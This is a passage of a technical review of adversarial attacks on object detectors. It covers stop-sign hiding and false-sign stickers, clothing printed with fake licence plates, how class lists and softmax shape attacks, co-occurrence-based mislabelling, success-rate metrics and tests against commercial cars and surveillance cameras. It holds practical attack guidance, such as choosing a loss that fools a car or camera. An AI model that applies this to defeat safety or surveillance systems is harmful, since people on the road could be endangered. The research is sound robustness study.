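The creation attack did better in three of the four tests. The comparison is not quite equal, because the poster could use any pattern over its whole surface, while the stickers had to work despite the visible parts of a real sign.

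Distance affected the two attacks in opposite ways. In separate outdoor tests, hiding a sign worked in 89 percent of frames at 20 to 25 metres but in 70 percent at 10 to 15 metres, because a nearby sign is easier to detect. The false sign worked in over 98 percent of frames at 5 to 10 metres on a cloudy day. On a sunny day, its success rate fell quickly beyond 15 metres, where reflections interfered with the pattern. Zhao and colleagues point out that both attacks could still be dangerous. A car that first detects a hidden sign at 10 metres may be too close to stop, and a false sign at the same distance could make it brake suddenly.

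The false sign also transferred better than the hiding stickers in one outdoor test. The poster computed on YOLOv3 fooled Mask R-CNN in 56.2 percent of frames, compared with 9 percent for the stickers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mask R-CNN is very sensitive to stop signs, which makes real ones harder to hide and false ones easier to create. But hiding stickers computed on Faster R-CNN transferred well to several other detectors, so the false sign's advantage isn't general.

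Mislabelling is harder to compare with hiding. The drive-by results for ShapeShifter suggest that a specific wrong label is harder to produce than a missing "stop sign" box, but all these physical tests used old detectors. Digital results for the mislabelling attack EBAD do not show whether the same is true of newer detectors, because mAP falls both when an object gets the wrong label and when it gets no box.

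### Clothing covered in number plates

An attacker can also create a false detection without computing a pattern. Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion* reports that the designer Kate Rose presented clothes printed with imitation licence plates at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas. The clothes target automated plate readers, which police mount on cars and along roads. According to Vice, a reader first checks whether something is a plate, then reads the characters and saves them with the time and location. Its detection step in effect has a class list with one entry, "plate".

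Rose got the idea from a researcher at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. He told her that plate readers already record picket fences and other junk, according to The Irish Times' *The fashion line designed to trick surveillance cameras*. The Parallax's *A hacker's fall fashion line features faux license plates. Here's why* reports that she tested her designs with software such as OpenALPR until it read them as plates. This took a lot of trial and error because some fonts failed and some fabrics worked better than others.

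She did not need gradients because the prints look like license plates, which are what the plate reader is built to find. Its only choices are "plate" and background, so it has no label for a plate that a person can tell is part of a shirt. One design spells out the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects against unreasonable searches, in the style of an old California plate.

Rose's stated aim is to fill surveillance databases with junk data, making them less useful and more expensive to run. Tom's Guide adds that the clothes might keep a plate reader from recording real plates nearby, but gives no measurements. That would be a hiding effect, and a plate reader that can record several plates in one image might still record them all. An operator could also delete readings that match no registered vehicle, which would remove most of the Fourth Amendment fragments from the database.

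## How the class list shapes what can be exploited

A licence-plate reader can only report plates, but a COCO detector has 80 labels that can compete for the same box. The detector also learns from its training photographs which labels tend to appear together, and it has no label for most things in the world. An attacker could exploit each of these properties, as well as the rules a camera or car uses to act on the labels. The evidence is uneven, and little of it comes from experiments that changed the class list.

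### When one label pushes out another

Suppose a person wears a coat with a pattern computed to raise the "giraffe" score. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the list has only two classes. For a box around the person, the network produces raw scores of 4 for "person", 1 for "giraffe" and 0 for background. A detector that uses softmax, such as Faster R-CNN, then computes

p_person = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.6 / 58.3 = 0.94

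If the pattern raises the raw "giraffe" score to 6 and changes nothing else, the softmax denominator grows to 459 and the "person" probability falls to 0.12. YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 apply a sigmoid to each class separately, so the "person" probability stays at 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.98 regardless of the "giraffe" score.

| Score after conversion | Raw "giraffe" score of 1 | Raw "giraffe" score of 6 |
|---|---|---|
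| "Person", softmax | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| "Giraffe", softmax | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| "Person", sigmoid | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| "Giraffe", sigmoid | 0.73 | 1.00 |

The 0.73 looks odd only because the example uses the same raw scores for both designs. A trained sigmoid detector would normally give an absent class a negative raw score.

The two designs also give the attacker different gradients. When an attacker minimises −log p_giraffe on a softmax detector, the gradient of the loss with respect to the raw "person" score is p_person, here 0.94, so each step pushes "person" down as well as "giraffe" up. With sigmoids, the same loss does not depend on the "person" score. The pattern might still lower that score by accident, because both scores come from the same pixels, but an attacker who wants to suppress "person" has to add a term for it to the loss.

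Even with softmax, an animal pattern does not always remove the "person" box. The box disappears once the raw "giraffe" score reaches about 4 at a threshold of 0.5, or about 6.2 at a threshold of 0.1. Low thresholds matter because software may keep more than the top label. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* that evaluations of Faster R-CNN and SSD treat each class probability separately, because the background probability is often higher than that of the correct class, even for objects on the class list.

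With sigmoids, the pattern normally just adds a "giraffe" box on top of the "person" box. It can replace "person" only if the software keeps one label per box or if NMS compares boxes of different classes. In either case, "giraffe" is kept because it scores nearly 1.00 and "person" scores 0.98.

A patch that looks like an animal to people may not work by raising the detector's score for that animal. *DAP* (2023) describes patches that resemble a dog, a cat or a bicycle and hide people from YOLOv3 and YOLOv3-tiny. A bicycle patch with simulated creases had a success rate of 76 percent. All three objects are COCO classes, but YOLOv3 scores each class independently, so a higher "dog" score could not have lowered the "person" score. The patches must have reduced the "person" score or the objectness score directly. The teddy-bear patch by Thys and colleagues is better evidence of competition between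 classes, because YOLOv2 labeled it as a teddy bear.

### Things that have no label

When an object's class is not on a detector's list, the detector can only ignore the object or box it as a listed class. Both errors happen without an attacker. Dhamija and colleagues tested detectors trained on VOC's 20 classes on photographs containing elephants, clocks, scissors and wrenches, none of which is a VOC class. In their examples, Faster R-CNN wrongly reported a cow with a score of 0.96 and a horse with a score of 0.93. RetinaNet, a one-pass detector with independent class scores, wrongly reported a cow with a score of 0.77.

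Dhamija and colleagues argue that a background class cannot stop a detector from giving unlisted objects a listed label, because training images contain only a few of the endless kinds of unlisted object. YOLO's objectness score is supposed to be high only for listed objects, but they found that it was also high for many unlisted ones. A COCO detector may therefore give a high objectness score to a pram, which isn't on its class list, and any label it then assigns will be wrong.

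How often each error occurs depends on the stage at which researchers count it. *NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traced 15,704 unlisted objects through a detector trained on 20 COCO classes. For 67.3 percent of them, at least one candidate box fitted the object with an IoU of 0.5 or more, and the detector gave every such box a listed label because it had no other labels to give. It labelled trucks as cars in 66 percent of cases. These figures include boxes with low winning scores, some of which a camera with a score threshold would discard.

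Zhang and colleagues then added a "not known" output, which covered both unlisted objects and plain background. The share of unlisted objects assigned to a listed class fell to 0.4 percent, but the detector reported only 0.52 percent of them as unknown. The detector keeps 100 boxes per image, and most of those boxes contained background. The median "not known" probability was 0.84 for background and 0.69 for unlisted objects, perhaps because an unlisted object often resembles a listed one.

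To help a detector find objects outside its class list, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate score to predict how well a box fits an object of any kind. When the detector used this score to choose its 100 boxes, it found 43.5 percent of the unlisted objects. Its mAP on the listed classes was 62.4 percent, compared with 63.3 percent for the original version. The original detector had therefore located many of the unlisted objects and then discarded them.

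When a detector uses a score threshold, its more common error with unlisted objects is to ignore them. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) trained Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR (a faster relative of DETR) on VOC or the driving dataset BDD100K, then tested them. They set each threshold to give the best mAP on listed classes and sorted the unlisted objects by similarity to those classes. A zebra counts as near because VOC includes horses, and a laptop because VOC includes televisions.

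Detectors were more likely to mislabel near objects and to ignore distant ones. Add-on methods for flagging unlisted objects correctly identified about 14 percent of the near ones. In the most distant group, methods that use the detector's output scores identified about 3 percent, and methods that use its internal features identified about 9 percent. Faster R-CNN trained on the driving data returned no boxes for 45 to 59 percent of the images in an older test set.

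Newer methods do better, although the measures are hard to compare. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) reports a method that found 39.2 percent of unlisted objects on one test set and gave 308 of them a listed label. Such a count depends on how many unlisted objects the images contain, so Montoya and colleagues divide it by that number. *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (2022) raises the more basic problem that it is unclear what should count as an object. If a car's tyres are objects, a detector that boxes only the car has missed four objects.

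These tests suggest which attacks would be easiest, though none of them involved an attacker. Someone who wants a detector to report a car could start with a truck, while someone trying to go undetected has a better chance with a shape that resembles nothing on the class list.

### Labels that appear together

Some labels often share a photograph, such as "chair" and "dining table", while others, such as "boat" and "stop sign", almost never do. Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, used this to plan mislabelling attacks. From a dataset's labels, they computed a table of

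p(class j | class i)

which estimates how likely the next object in a photograph is to belong to class j when class i is present. In one example, the value for a chair given a table was 0.46.

Suppose the photograph shows two birds and the attacker wants the lower one labelled as a table. The program draws labels for other objects at random from the "table" row, in proportion to their probabilities. It might relabel the upper bird as a chair and add a second chair that isn't in the photograph, using typical distances and sizes from the dataset. Cai and colleagues call these extra changes helpers. The attack starts with no helpers and adds them one at a time, checking after each whether the target detector gives the false label. It makes at most six queries.

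They computed whole-image perturbations on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 together and tested them on six other detectors, using 500 photographs from each of two datasets. The table gives the average percentage success rate across those six detectors, calculated from their results when each pixel value could change by at most 20 out of 255.

| Attack | VOC photographs | COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Changes only the chosen object | 28.9 | 18.6 |
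| Adds helpers with random labels | 40.3 | 27.9 |
| Adds helpers from the co-occurrence table | 45.7 | 30.4 |

Random helpers account for most of the gain, perhaps partly because an attack with helpers can try again after a failure. The co-occurrence table adds about 5 points on VOC and 2.5 on COCO, so these detectors seem to use learned co-occurrence, but not heavily. An attack counted as successful if the false label appeared with an IoU above 0.3, even if the correct label remained.

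Learned co-occurrence between classes matters more when the defender checks for it explicitly. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane and colleagues, 2022) attacks systems that reject a set of labels if any two of them never appeared together in the training data. If an attacker makes the detector label a pedestrian crossing as a boat but leaves the stop sign next to it unchanged, the system rejects the labels. If the attacker also changes the stop sign's label to water, the scene becomes plausible.

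The attacker in this study had a single attempt and no feedback. To choose the helper labels, Cai and colleagues measured in advance how often an attack could turn each class into every other class. For each of the other objects in the photograph, the program then picked the label with the highest measured success rate among those that co-occur with the target label. The table gives the percentage of VOC photographs in which the chosen object got its false label and the whole set of labels passed the check. The pixel limit was 30, and the last column averages the results for RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN and FoveaBox.

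| Attack | Faster R-CNN, white-box | Three other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Labels chosen without the co-occurrence table | 35.4 | 28.8 |
| Only the chosen object changed | 66.2 | 35.7 |
| Consistent labels chosen at random | 91.6 | 51.7 |
| Consistent labels chosen by measured success | 93.0 | 53.5 |

The check stopped many careless attacks but few informed ones. Attacks that changed a single object often passed, probably in part because "person" appears alongside almost every other VOC class. Picking the easiest labels added less than 2 points here, so the choice among consistent labels made little difference.

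These results assume that the attacker has the same class list and co-occurrence table as the defender, which Cai and colleagues acknowledge is rarely true. The table may be easy to approximate, since the rows of the VOC and COCO tables had an average correlation of 0.90 for the 20 classes the datasets share. But if the defender used a private list with different classes, the attacker would have to guess which labels exist and which ones appear together.

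### What the system does with the label

Whether a false label matters depends on the software that receives it. For example, if a detector labels a person as something else, a security camera that alerts a guard only for "person" will raise no alert, but a car that uses the same detector and brakes for any box in its path will still brake.

| Detector's output | Camera | Car |
|---|---|---|
| "Person" | alerts | brakes |
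| "Person" and "giraffe" | alerts | brakes |
| "Giraffe" only | does nothing | brakes |
| No box | does nothing | drives on |

The giraffe coat works as well against the camera as an attack that removes the box, but it fails against the car. In the softmax example, the probability that the box contains some listed object even rises, from 0.98 to just under 1.00.

The attacker should therefore choose the loss to suit the system. Minimising the highest "person" score is enough to fool the camera, but fooling the car requires minimising the highest score of any class, as ACTIVE does for vehicles. Most studies of person-hiding patches report AP or success rates for "person" alone, which suits the camera. A patch that made the detector label every pedestrian as another class would score perfectly by that measure but would not fool the car.

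The same rule also limits creation attacks, because it effectively shortens the class list after detection. A false giraffe does not trigger the camera, so only one of COCO's 80 labels can raise a false alarm, whereas any of them could make the car brake.

A real vehicle would probably treat boxes differently depending on their labels, because it has to predict how objects will move. For example, Zhang and colleagues note that an unfamiliar zebra may walk into the road, but a fallen tree will not. A wrong label could therefore cause a wrong prediction even if the vehicle reacts to the object. They suggest giving unlisted objects a broad category, such as "animal".

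The detector had 60 of COCO's 80 classes on its list. Of the objects from the other 20, it found 40.9 percent and assigned the correct broad category to 26.7 percent. A planner that relied on the broad category would therefore lack the right one for almost three quarters of unlisted objects, even without an attack.

### Longer, shorter and merged lists

The claim that a longer or shorter class list makes a detector easier to attack rests on arithmetic and indirect evidence, because the patch studies by Thys, Wu and their colleagues left each detector's list unchanged. To test it directly, researchers would train one detector design on all 80 COCO classes, on a few merged groups and on "person" alone, then compute the same attack against each version.

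The arithmetic suggests that a long class list helps an attacker against softmax. Suppose "person" has a raw score of 4, background has 0 and the other 79 COCO classes have −3 each. The probability of "person" is then 0.92. If an adversarial pattern raises all 79 scores by 3 points, "person" drops to 0.41, although each of those classes still has a probability below 0.01. If "person" is the only class, its probability is e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1) = 0.98, the same as with a sigmoid, and the attacker can lower it only by changing the "person" and background scores.

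But a shorter class list may still leave another score competing with the person score. A detector trained to find only people learns to treat any giraffes in its training photographs as background, so a giraffe pattern might raise the background score and still hide the wearer. Sigmoid detectors score each class independently, so the number of classes should matter less to them.

More classes could also help the defender. Dhamija and colleagues suggest that training on extra categories keeps a detector from assigning look-alikes to the classes an operator cares about. *Expanding Low Density Latent Regions for Open Set Object Detection* (Han, 2022) gives an example in which a Faster R-CNN trained on VOC labels a zebra "horse" with high confidence. Adding "zebra" to the class list would give the detector a correct label for the animal. Merging classes removes some errors by definition. If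 "car" and "truck" become "vehicle", an attacker gains nothing by making the detector confuse the two.

Cai and colleagues attacked the same COCO-trained detectors using VOC and COCO photographs, which allows a partial comparison. For the VOC photographs, they discarded any label outside VOC's 20. When the attack changed only the chosen object, it succeeded 28.9 percent of the time on VOC photographs and 18.6 percent on COCO photographs, where all 80 labels were available. The longer list therefore did not make a randomly chosen false label easier to produce. However, the photographs and target labels also differed, and discarding labels afterwards does not change how the network scores an image.

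In measurements without an attacker, the length of the class list had no simple effect either. Zhang and colleagues added COCO's classes in random order, 20 at a time. mAP on the listed classes was 52.6 percent with 20 classes, 43.6 with 40, 43.8 with 60 and 44.5 with 80. The share of unlisted objects found was 42.5 percent with 20 classes, 33.1 with 40 and 40.9 with 60.

The training method can matter more than the number of training classes for finding unlisted objects. In *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World*, Inkawhich (2024) took a method for finding objects of any kind and trained it on five VOC classes. It found more unlisted objects than an older method trained on all 20.

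Which classes are on the list may matter more than how many there are. When Liu and colleagues trained DPatch for different target labels, "person" was among the harder ones to produce and "tv" among the easier. When engineers train a detector on attacked images, one class can dominate the loss. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) addresses this by dividing each class's loss by its number of objects, so that common classes do not get most of the protection. Robustness can therefore differ between classes on the same list.

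### The case for shared features

On a rival view, the weakness lies in the image features a detector computes before it assigns labels, and the class list matters little. Several results support this view. The OSFD attack, which distorts backbone features instead of targeting labels, nearly disabled several detectors, and a patch that Wu and colleagues computed from images of people also hid horses and buses.

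*Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (2018) also points to a weakness at an early stage of detection. It attacked five two-stage and eight single-stage detectors with faint perturbations confined to small areas of background. In a two-stage detector, one network proposes candidate boxes before a classifier chooses among classes such as "person" and "car". The paper treats single-stage detectors as an upgraded form of that network, so both kinds share a similar weak point.

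Attacks often fail to transfer between detectors with the same class list, which suggests that the list is not the main source of weakness. The perturbations by Xie and colleagues barely affected a second Faster R-CNN with the same 20 classes but a different backbone. A shared backbone appears to help transfer more than a shared class list does. The OSFD attack did more damage to DINO when Winter and colleagues computed it on a detector with the same type of backbone than on one with a different type, although those two detectors also differed in other ways.

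The class list still influences the features a detector learns, because training adjusts the backbone to tell the listed classes apart from each other and from background. It is unclear how strong this influence is. Dhamija and colleagues found high objectness scores for unlisted objects, which suggests that much of what a detector learns applies to objects in general. That would explain why, in the work of Thys and colleagues, a patch that lowered objectness hid far more people than one that lowered the class score.

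The evidence on hiding attacks fits better with a weakness in the detector's general features than with a strong dependence on the class list. An attacker can suppress a box through those features without needing any particular competing label. Mislabelling and creation attacks depend more on the list, because even an attacker who has found a weakness in the backbone needs a target class that is on the list and a system that reacts to that class.

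## What reported success rates mean and how far attacks transfer

The success rates reported for attacks on detectors range from under 10 to almost 100 percent, but the same rate can describe very different results in two studies. Researchers choose their own score thresholds, overlap rules, distances and angles, and they count frames in some studies and people in others. Some test a pattern on the detector they computed it for, which is much easier to fool than an unknown one.

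### One video, four success rates

Suppose a camera films one person in a patterned shirt for 100 frames. In 20 frames, the detector draws a full "person" box with a score above 0.7. In 25 frames, a full box scores between 0.5 and 0.7. In 15 frames, a box scores above 0.7 but covers only the head and shoulders, with an IoU of 0.3. In the other 40 frames, no box on the wearer scores above 0.5.

| Rule for success | Success rate |
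|---|---|
| No box with a score above 0.7 and an IoU of at least 0.5 | 80% of frames |
| No box with a score above 0.5 and an IoU of at least 0.5 | 55% of frames |
| No box on the wearer with a score above 0.5 | 40% of frames |
| Wearer stays hidden for the whole video | 0 of 1 people |

The first rate suits a researcher comparing two patterns under the same rule, while the last matters more to someone who wants to walk past a camera that raises an alert after a single detection.

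Some studies report the drop in a detector's performance instead of a success rate. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) cut YOLOv3's mAP by a median of more than 95 percent on footage of military and civilian vehicles at least a kilometre away. They had the detector's weights and added a faint perturbation to the video itself, so this high figure is not directly comparable with results for printed patches and does not show what paint or paper on a vehicle could do at that distance.

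The choice of measure can reverse a finding. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked a YOLOv3 trained to find cars from above. They pasted patches into photographs, either on the car's roof or as three strips on the ground around it. They trained some patches with simulated weather, such as rain, fog and snow, and others without it. The table gives the average reduction in the car's objectness score, and the detector's mAP, both in percent. A higher reduction or a lower mAP means a stronger attack.

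| Patch | Roof, objectness reduction | Roof, mAP | Around car, objectness reduction | Around car, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.2 | – | 56.2 |
| Random pattern | 29.1 | 20.0 | 20.7 | 27.3 |
| Trained without weather | 72.6 | 6.0 | 85.5 | 7.5 |
| Trained with weather | 53.8 | 4.1 | 79.4 | 4.9 |

Woo and Lee conclude from the objectness scores that simulated weather does not help. But the mAP results show that it made both patches stronger, with or without weather added to the test photographs.

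### The plain patch as a control

A patch can hide some people just by covering part of the body, as the noise patch of Thys and colleagues showed. To measure this effect, researchers repeat the test with a plain patch of the same size in the same place. Subtracting the plain patch's success rate from the adversarial patch's can understate the effect of the pattern.

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, propose a conditional attack success rate (cASR) instead. They first paste a grey patch onto the person in each test image and keep only the images in which the model still finds the person. Then they replace the grey patch with the adversarial one and count the failures:

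cASR = (1 / |G|) Σ_(i in G) f_i

G is the set of images in which the model finds the person behind the grey patch, and |G| is its size. f_i is 1 if the model fails to find the person in image i with the adversarial patch, and 0 if it finds them. The person counts as found only if a box has an IoU of at least 0.5.

Suppose a detector finds 200 people when they wear no patch. The grey patch hides 30 of them. The adversarial patch hides 110, including 25 of the 30 that the grey patch hides.

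| | Adversarial patch hides | Adversarial patch does not hide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey patch hides | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Grey patch does not hide | 85 | 85 | 170 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The raw success rate is 110 / 200, or 55 percent. Subtracting the grey patch's 15 percent gives 40 percent. The conditional rate is 85 / 170, or 50 percent.

The subtraction gives a lower figure for two reasons. It takes away all 30 people hidden by the grey patch, although the adversarial patch hid only 25 of them. It also divides by all 200 people, including the 30 who cannot show whether the pattern adds anything because the grey patch was enough to hide them. The gap between the two figures grows when the grey patch hides many people. If it hid 120 of the 200 and the adversarial patch hid everyone, the difference would be 40 percent and the conditional rate 100 percent.

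According to Liang and colleagues, the control matters most for models that draw tight boxes. When a patch covers the middle of the body, a tight box is more likely than a loose one to fall below the IoU threshold, so a raw success rate would make models that draw tighter boxes look more vulnerable to the attack.

Conditional rates may not be directly comparable between models, because each model has a different set of images in G. In one test with 999 street photographs, one model's set contained only 305. People whom a detector still finds behind a grey patch are probably easier to detect in general, so two models with the same conditional rate may not have been tested on equally hard images. Liang and colleagues also pasted all their patches digitally, so their conditional rates for eleven models, from 9.2 to 78.3 percent, do not account for any effectiveness the patches would lose when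 printed.

Without a control, researchers can credit the pattern with damage that any patch would do. In Woo and Lee's tests, a random pattern on the roof lowered mAP by 36 points, compared with 50 points for the patch trained without weather. They attribute the loss mainly to the computed patterns. The objectness scores support this, but about 70 percent of the mAP loss came from having any colourful rectangle on the roof.

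### The gap between screen and print

Woo and Lee also compare patches on screen with printed ones, but they take the printed results from an earlier study, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Du and colleagues put a paper patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on car roofs, or laid three 3.2-metre strips around the cars. They filmed one street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

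The attack used the detector's weights, so the results show how much effectiveness it loses when printed, but not the further loss when it is transferred to another detector. The table gives the percentage reduction in objectness for cars parked on the street in sunlight. The figures for the printed attack are calculated from the ratios in the paper.

| Patch | On screen | Printed, grey car | Printed, white car |
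|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 71 | 75 | 72 |
| Around the car | 81 | 57 | 25 |

The strips around the car worked better than the roof patch on screen but worse in print, while the roof patch lost no effectiveness when printed. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, which small placement errors or a change of viewpoint can disturb. A roof patch stays with the car. This explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by deliberately moving the strips.

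The roof patch sometimes lost more of its effect when printed. In the car park, it reduced objectness by 88 percent on screen, but in print the figure was 79 percent for a blue car, 49 percent for the grey one and 25 percent for the white one. A random pattern achieved 51 percent on screen in the same car park. Du and colleagues printed no random or plain patch, so it is unclear whether the computed pattern had more effect on the grey and white cars than a random or plain one would have had.

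A lower score hides a car only if it falls below the detection threshold. In one example, the strips cut a car's score from 0.914 to 0.288, which would hide it at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.25.

### Many attacks under the same conditions

Outdoor tests are hard to compare because the light, the viewpoint and the camera change from one study to the next. In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) avoided this by testing in the CARLA simulator. They put the patterns from 23 published attacks on simulated people, vehicles and traffic signs, then rendered each pattern in the same places and weather and from the same angles. They ran 48 detectors on the images, and the attacks were not designed for most of these detectors.

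Their success rate is the relative drop in recall:

ASR = 1 − recall with the pattern / recall without it

If a detector finds 90 of 100 people in ordinary clothes and 72 in patterned ones, the attack success rate is 20 percent. Most attacks on person detection stayed below that level, including the patterns by Wu et al. and Xu et al., AdvCaT, and AdvTexture, the most effective of the group. Success rates for attacks on vehicles varied much more. ACTIVE exceeded 70 percent against some detectors, while other camouflages never reached 20 percent.

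Lian and colleagues suggest that vehicle attacks do better because researchers optimise them on 3D models, whereas many person attacks use flat patches that work only from certain angles. AdvTexture fits this explanation, since it was designed to work on any piece of a garment. But AdvCaT was also optimised on a 3D body, so optimising in 3D can't be the whole reason.

The attacks generally performed worse than in their original papers. Lian and colleagues suggest that newer detectors and a wider range of test conditions may explain this, but their results cannot fully separate the two. Most of the attacks had limited success against recent YOLO models and RTMDet. However, accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict robustness, so the most accurate detector may not be the hardest to fool.

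The simulator may bias the benchmark toward ACTIVE, because CARLA runs on Unreal Engine 4 and ACTIVE also tested its camouflage in that engine. The benchmark leaves out printing and real cameras, so it measures how well a pattern works against new detectors and from new viewpoints, but not how well it works once printed and captured by a real camera. It also contains none of the newest patterns, such as AdvTiles.

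### Traffic signs and commercial cars

A commercial product is harder to attack than a downloaded detector because the attacker usually doesn't know the network or what the software does with its output. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims that its altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system. The broadest test so far suggests that such attacks do not transfer easily from one car to another.

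In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. One could recognise only stop signs, two only speed-limit signs, and one both. The team tried three attacks meant to hide signs: the stickers by Eykholt and colleagues, the stickers by Zhao and colleagues, and FTE (2022). The original code was not public, so they rebuilt all three. On the detectors from the original papers, the rebuilt versions succeeded about as often as the originals or more often.

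To attack the cars, the researchers computed each pattern on two substitute detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The substitutes had to recognise the sign being attacked. COCO has no class for speed-limit signs, so the researchers trained separate detectors for those on ARTS, a traffic-sign dataset. The substitute's class list can therefore restrict even a hiding attack, although the attacker can get around this by training a new substitute.

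The researchers drove each car towards the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking garage, in sunny weather. They tested three attacks with two substitutes and five pairings of car and sign, and ran each of the 30 combinations three times.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper (%) | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9 | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1 | 1 of 10 |
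| FTE | 89.8 | 0 of 10 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked, and both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The other 28 never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. The attack with the best published transfer rate did worst, so a high rate on research models did not predict which attack would work on a car.

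Wang and colleagues think one major cause is memory. They showed a sign to each parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. A car with this kind of memory needs to detect a sign only briefly during its approach, so an attack has to prevent detection throughout the approach.

Suppose the car has m independent chances to register a sign, and an attack works at each chance with probability x. A hiding attack conceals a real sign for the whole approach with probability x^m, while a creation attack makes the car register a false sign at least once with probability 1 − (1 − x)^m. With x = 0.8 and m = 5, the hiding attack succeeds 33 percent of the time and the creation attack almost always.

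In practice, x changes with distance. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the approach into n equal stretches and estimate the hiding rate as

Π_i (f_i)^(d / (n·v·t))

Here f_i is the share of frames in which the attack works in stretch i, d is the length of the approach, v is the car's speed and t is the time the car needs to memorise a sign. The exponent is the number of chances the car gets in each stretch. At 30 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres in a tenth of a second, so if it needs that long to memorise a sign, a 5-metre stretch gives it almost four chances.

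The three attacks were reprinted and measured outdoors on research detectors. The table gives, in percent, the average success rate per frame and the estimated rate for the whole approach. The transfer results are averages over six detectors.

| Attack | White-box, per frame | White-box, whole approach | Transfer, per frame | Transfer, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
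| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

A hiding attack can fail if it is weak over just one part of the car's approach. In the white-box test, the stickers by Eykholt and colleagues hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10 percent of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a car that remembers detections from earlier frames would very probably register it.

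Memory has the opposite effect on creation attacks. Zhao and colleagues' false stop sign has an estimated success rate of 87.6 percent in the white-box setting and 64.2 percent after transfer, far above the rates for their hiding stickers. These rates are only calculated, because Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the four cars.

The formula treats each chance as independent, which probably makes hiding look harder than it is. The detector receives much the same image at two moments a tenth of a second apart, so an attack that works at one is likely to work at the next.

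Memory also does not explain the results on the cars. The car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, and the car on which two attacks succeeded has memory. Poor transfer to an unknown network is a simpler explanation for most of the failed attacks.

The low speed may also have contributed. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres at 5 mph and less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the cars in this test had many more chances to detect each sign than they would on a road. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. They base this on each brand's total sales, but they tested only one model per brand, and other models may use different software.

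### Claims about surveillance cameras in 2026

In 2026, two projects drew attention with patterns meant to defeat surveillance cameras. The evidence for both comes mainly from demonstrations and the makers' own statements.

The Berlin artist Simon Weckert designed a shirt with blurry green and pink shapes after police installed cameras with object recognition at Kotbusser Tor, a busy subway stop. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes trying the shirt in front of Weckert's own camera, which ran a version of YOLO. The "person" box disappeared whenever Koebler held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he took it away.

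This shows the shirt can hide a person from that detector at close range. Koebler held the shirt up instead of wearing it, so it was probably flatter than it would be on a moving body and may have covered more of him. He doesn't mention testing a plain shirt, which would have shown how much of the effect came from covering his body.

Weckert says the shirt works against YOLO, but that he cannot vouch for its effect on the cameras at Kottbusser Tor because police have not disclosed what software they use. He also plans a new pattern for every new version of YOLO, which suggests he does not expect the current one to keep working.

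The other project, noRecognition, comes from Bill Swearingen, a security specialist in Kansas City. He built a system that generates patterns, tests them on detectors and learns from the results. Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) reports 31.7 million digital tests, but that figure doesn't measure how often the patterns work. A search this large can also find patterns that happen to suit its test images, so the best ones need to be tested again on images not used in the search.

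Swearingen says his patterns have beaten all 11 open-source detectors he has tried, but this does not mean that one pattern beats all 11. He told Fast Company that he considers beating a single model a solved problem and is now looking for one pattern that works across many. That matches the academic results, in which white-box attacks often succeed and transfer is much less reliable. Transfer matters in practice because someone walking through a city wears the same shirt past cameras that run different software.

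Accounts differ on how close the 11 detectors are to real products. TechSpot describes them as open-source and says they include software used in systems associated with Flock, which makes licence-plate cameras, and Axon, which makes police body cameras. Hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026) says some of the models came directly from deployed cameras. Even a model taken from a camera is only one part of the product, and the surrounding software can change the result substantially, as the cars with sign memory show.

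Swearingen's strongest claim comes from a test on a live camera. During DEF CON in August 2026, he and the car channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. He told TechCrunch that this proved the pattern works. Cluley (2026) reports in *An "invisible" car?* that the camera recorded the car but its software logged nothing, although the wheels had caused difficulty.

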